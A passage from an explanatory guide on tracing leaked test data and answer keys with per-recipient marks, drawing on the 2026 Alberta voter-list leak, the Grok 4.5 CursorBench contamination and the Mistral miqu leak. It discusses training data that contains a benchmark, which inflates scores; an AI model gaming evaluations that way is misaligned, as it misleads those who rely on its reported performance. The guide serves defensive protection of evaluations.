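A signed hash can't rule out that the developer framed a recipient. An outside law firm could rule this out by making the marked copies and sending them directly to the recipients, but the developer would then have to trust the law firm.

A short calculation separates the two probabilities. Suppose all twelve copies were equally likely to leak, and the register names the wrong copy once in 1,000 cases, with each of the eleven wrong copies equally likely. A text from any other copy then has a 1 in 11,000 chance of being traced to copy 7. By Bayes' theorem,

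P(copy 7 | match) = (1/12 × 0.999) / (1/12 × 0.999 + 11/12 × 1/11,000) = 99.9%.

The probability that Evaluator E is at fault depends on how likely each explanation was to begin with. The middle column of this table has invented estimates for a leak from copy 7. D13 would have appeared on the forum in all six cases, so the match doesn't change how likely they are relative to each other.

| Explanation | After the match | After the logs |
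|---|---|---|
| An employee of Evaluator E leaked it on purpose | 15% | 3% |
| An employee of Evaluator E was careless | 30% | 5% |
| A subcontractor leaked it | 20% | 3% |
| An intruder took it from Evaluator E | 25% | 87% |
| It came from the developer's archive | 8% | 1% |
| Somebody framed Evaluator E | 2% | under 1% |

At this point the developer can be 99.9 per cent sure which copy leaked, but only 45 per cent sure that one of Evaluator E's employees is to blame and 15 per cent sure that the leak was deliberate. A better mark could raise only the first of these figures.

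The last column adds evidence from Evaluator E's logs, which show that an unknown account downloaded the evaluator's whole project folder a week before the forum post. Suppose the logs would show this 40 per cent of the time if an intruder took the file, and 2 per cent of the time otherwise, because of an unrelated break-in. The probability of an intruder rises to 0.25 × 0.4 / (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.02), or 87 per cent, and the probability that an employee is to blame falls to about 8 per cent. Evaluator E might still be responsible for poor security, which would be a separate accusation.

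### The Alberta voter list

In 2026 Elections Alberta faced these uncertainties in public, when invented names in a leaked voter list matched those in one party's copy.

In late March, an anonymous source told the journalist Jen Gerson that the Centurion Project, a separatist group led by the political organiser David Parker, was giving its volunteers access to what looked like the whole list. The source had got in with a throwaway email account. Gerson reported this to the office on 31 March (Gerson, *Elections Alberta's massive failure could have put people in danger*). On 10 April the election commissioner replied that her evidence was "compelling" but did not show that the group had obtained the data illegitimately, and closed the complaint (Mason (2026), *Elections Alberta says it could not investigate voter info breach sooner*). A second tip, on 21 April, did not lead to an investigation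 either.

Gerson argues that the office could have settled the matter by signing up and running a few searches. The invented names would have supplied the missing evidence, because no phone book or commercial database should contain people who exist only in one party's copy. Whether the office was allowed to look is disputed. Since 2025 the law has required "reasonable grounds to believe an offence has occurred" before an investigation. Elections Alberta had warned the legislature that this change would prevent its commissioner from reviewing records until she was already satisfied that there had been a breach. The justice minister's office denies that the law prevented an investigation.

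A developer is under no such restriction and should look up a mark even on slight suspicion. Only an accusation needs strong evidence, because it can harm an innocent recipient and a search does not.

On 27 April another tip led investigators to search the group's database, where they found the invented names from a list issued in 2025 to the Republican Party of Alberta, a small pro-independence party. Global News reports that Parker had insisted the database contained public information, but the invented names are strong evidence against that. Elections Alberta also had to consider whether it had leaked the list itself. Its *Alleged Inappropriate Distribution of List of Electors* (2026) states that there had been no breach of its databases or systems.

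The office obtained its injunction on 30 April, and the database went offline that day. But the office's lawyer, Joey Redman, told the judge he didn't know how the list had reached the group. He said a representative of the party might have handed it over, or somebody might have picked it up from a desk.

The party denied wrongdoing. Its leader, Cameron Davies, told the Western Standard that it had given vendors access to the list for party business, as the law allows, and had ordered all of them to stop using it when it learned of the alleged misuse. The Centurion Project said it had relied on a third party for its data, and Parker told Global News the group had "legally rented it".

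These accounts are consistent with one another. A vendor could have rented the data to the group without the party's knowledge, or the party could have supplied the list itself. The database would have contained the same invented names either way, so they showed which copy the data came from but not who passed it on.

That gap matters less under Elections Alberta's view of the law. The office told the Western Standard that a party is responsible if a contractor misuses the list while working for it. On that view, the office could hold the party responsible for a vendor's leak without proving that anyone in the party knew about it. It would still have to show that the leak came through the party or a vendor rather than a thief.

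### Copies of the leaked copy

In response to the court order, the Centurion Project named 23 people who had received full copies and another 545 who had used the online database, according to *More than 550 people accessed renegade voter list database*, a news report republished by FIPA, a Canadian privacy association. Elections Alberta sent them all letters telling them to stop using the data. CJME, a radio station, later reported that two of the letters were duplicates, which reduced the number of full copies to 21.

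Even this list was probably incomplete. The Canadian Press' *Scope of access to leaked Alberta voter list may be incomplete* (2026) reports that two of the agency's journalists opened the database on the day it was taken down, but only one got a letter.

If the 21 people received unaltered copies, their copies all contain the same invented names. If one of them published the list next year, the names would again lead to the Republican Party of Alberta, even if the party had kept its own copy locked away since April. Likewise, once copy 7 has been on a forum, finding D13 on a second website gives almost no new evidence about Evaluator E.

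Investigators traced the database to the party's copy within two days. *Alberta’s elections agency calls for stricter voter list changes, more authority* (Farrell, 2026) reports that several investigations, including one by the RCMP, Canada's federal police, were still under way on 1 December. There is also a proposed class action against the provincial government, Elections Alberta, the party and Parker. No court had tested its allegations when *Lawsuit filed over voter privacy breach affecting almost three million Albertans* (Farrell, 2026) described it in June.

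The province has meanwhile passed Bill 44, which raises the maximum fine for misusing the list from $100,000 to $1 million and makes recipients liable if there is a breach. The bill received royal assent on 3 December, but Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta’s voter privacy and fatality inquiries bill gets royal assent* (2026) notes that some provisions may not yet be in force.

### Accidents and the Mistral leak

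A match in a model leaves even more room for innocent explanations, because training data comes from many places and few people read it. Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, was the first model that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Cursor left its own coding test, CursorBench, out of the results it announced for the model. According to razomua.media's *Grok 4.5 Released with Acknowledged Benchmark Contamination*, Cursor explained that an early snapshot of its codebase had accidentally got into the training data. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, though Cursor didn't know how large.

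Suppose Cursor had put an identifier in that snapshot and Grok 4.5 had recited it. The match would have been correct, but an accusation of cheating would still have been wrong if Cursor's account is accurate. Adding a folder to the training data by mistake leaves the same trace in the model as adding it to raise a score. To tell which happened, an investigator would need records of who added the folder and what they knew about its contents.

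The score was unreliable in either case, so Cursor didn't have to determine intent before leaving it out. Likewise, when a recipient's model matches, a developer can disregard the result immediately and investigate the cause afterwards.

The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports a separate internal inquiry at Cursor later that summer, in the weeks before SpaceX's AI unit introduced an agent called Grok Bot in August. SpaceX was buying Cursor at the time. When two companies are merging or building a product together, it can be hard to distinguish the recipient of test data from its owner, so an agreement on that data should say which of their joint projects may use it.

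An earlier case involved a leaked model rather than leaked test data. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model called miqu-1-70b online. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, then wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a watermarked version of an old Mistral model. Mensch didn't say in the post whether each customer had a different watermark, or whether Mistral used the watermark to find the employee, so the case is only weak evidence that per-recipient marks work.

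### What to do after a match

The developer should save the evidence before contacting anyone. Pixel Envy's *Elections Alberta Investigating Provincial Elector List Published by Separatist Activists* describes how the Centurion Project's tool went offline while the blogger was still examining it. A leaked file can disappear just as quickly once the person who posted it learns of an investigation. The developer should save the whole page with its address and the time, compute a hash of what it saved, and ask an outside lawyer or auditor to do the same independently. It should also record the searches that found nothing, because if D13 is on the forum and the other 23 dummies are not, those 23 failed searches are part of the evidence.

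Stopping further damage may also be urgent. Elections Alberta wrote to the group one day after the tip and was in court two days later. A developer that finds its answer key on a public website can ask the site to remove it as soon as it has saved the evidence, without naming a suspect.

Next, the developer should question the recipient, starting with neutral requests:

- Who had access to the file, including subcontractors?
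- Where did they store it, and did anyone convert or copy it?
- Did anyone put it into an AI service?
- What do the access logs show for the weeks before the leak?

It shouldn't mention D13 yet. An employee who doesn't know which item exposed the copy can't tailor an explanation to it, and the developer may need similar dummies again.

Elections Alberta publicly named the Republican Party's copy on 30 April, and Davies said that day that the office had not officially contacted the party. His explanation about vendors appeared the following day. The office had good reason to act quickly because the home addresses of millions of people were exposed. Leaked chemistry questions rarely put anyone in danger, so a developer can usually wait a few days to hear the recipient's explanation before telling others.

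A recipient may refuse to answer. Parker did not sign a sworn statement that Elections Alberta had demanded, and his lawyer told reporters that the agency had no right to compel one while a penal investigation was under way. A private company has even less power to demand answers, so its contract should require the recipient to keep access logs, name its subcontractors, report suspected breaches immediately and answer questions within a fixed time. Elections Alberta has recommended comparable rules for voter data, including regulation of outside service providers and immediate disclosure of suspected breaches, according to Calgary Dispatch's *Elections Alberta calls for voter privacy reforms and expanded investigative authority* (2026).

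The developer should then use new dummies and identifiers in future deliveries to every recipient. Everyone who read the forum has seen D13, and if the developer explains the match, Evaluator E will know what a dummy item looks like. The developer should keep the old entries in the register and mark them as public from the date of the leak, so that nobody later treats another sighting of D13 as a new leak by Evaluator E.

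If the forum post contains 40 questions, the developer should also retire at least those 40. Whoever posted them probably has the other 260, so the developer should treat those as doubtful until it knows more. In the meantime, it can send out less, as Alberta's government did in September when it temporarily reduced the parties' copies of the voter list to the number of voters in each area, with no names or addresses (Farrell (2026), in *Alberta changes voter list rules, eyes new legislation after privacy breach*).

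Legal action comes last, and the standard of proof depends on the claim. A contract can make the recipient responsible for its copy whatever happens to it, as Bill 44 does for voter lists. The developer would then need to prove little more than that the text came from that copy and that the leak didn't start in the developer's own archive. This is harsh on a recipient that took good care of the file and was robbed, and it gives that recipient a reason to keep quiet about the break-in. A fairer contract would reduce the recipient's liability if it kept proper logs and reported the breach promptly.

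Trade-secret claims depend more on what people knew. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. A signed agreement and a register of marked copies help to show this. To win against a company that trained a model on the leaked test, the developer would generally also have to show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained or disclosed the test improperly. A mark in the model doesn't prove that, but once the developer has written to tell the company what it has, the company will find it much harder to claim that any later use was unknowing.

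Harsh penalties do little if nobody can investigate. Elections Alberta made this objection to Bill 44 in its annual report, and the same objection applies to a contract that sets a large penalty for leaks but gives no right to see the logs.

### Telling recipients about the marks

Recipients who know that their copies are marked may take better care of them, and some who would have leaked a copy may decide not to. But they may also look for the marks and remove them. In a hypothetical example, a developer sends out 100 copies. If it keeps the marks secret, ten copies leak and it traces eight. If it announces the marks, five leak and it traces two. Announcing them leaves three leaks untraced instead of two, but halves the total number of leaks. A lower tracing rate can be worth accepting in such a case, because the main purpose is to keep the questions secret. Nobody appears to have measured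 the real effect on test data.

Alberta's experience doesn't establish how well disclosure deters leaks. The use of invented names was evidently not common knowledge, since Gerson, who could recognise a voter file from its structure, learned of it only from later reporting. Whoever passed on the party's copy either didn't know about the names or failed to remove them.

Although the names are now public knowledge, they are still hard to remove from a list of about three million people. Someone with a single copy could delete everyone who doesn't appear in other databases, but would also lose many real voters. Someone with two parties' copies could compare them. Identifiers are much harder to hide in a test of 300 questions, because an expert can read it all in a few days and remove anything that looks odd.

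Announcing the marks also makes it easier to frame a recipient. A contractor who knows that each copy contains unique questions has a reason to collect a competitor's questions, and a recipient accused over one dummy item can more plausibly argue that somebody planted it. The developer should therefore use several kinds of mark, including at least one that can't be reproduced without access to the whole copy.

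As with hidden instructions, the best compromise is to tell recipients, preferably in the contract, that their copies are marked, but not how. However, a developer should expect to reveal one kind of mark whenever it makes an accusation. Elections Alberta's public statement mentioned only "specific security features", but its lawyer had to tell the court that these were fake names to explain the match. If a developer can prove its case with the dummy items, it can keep the choice sites secret for the next leak.
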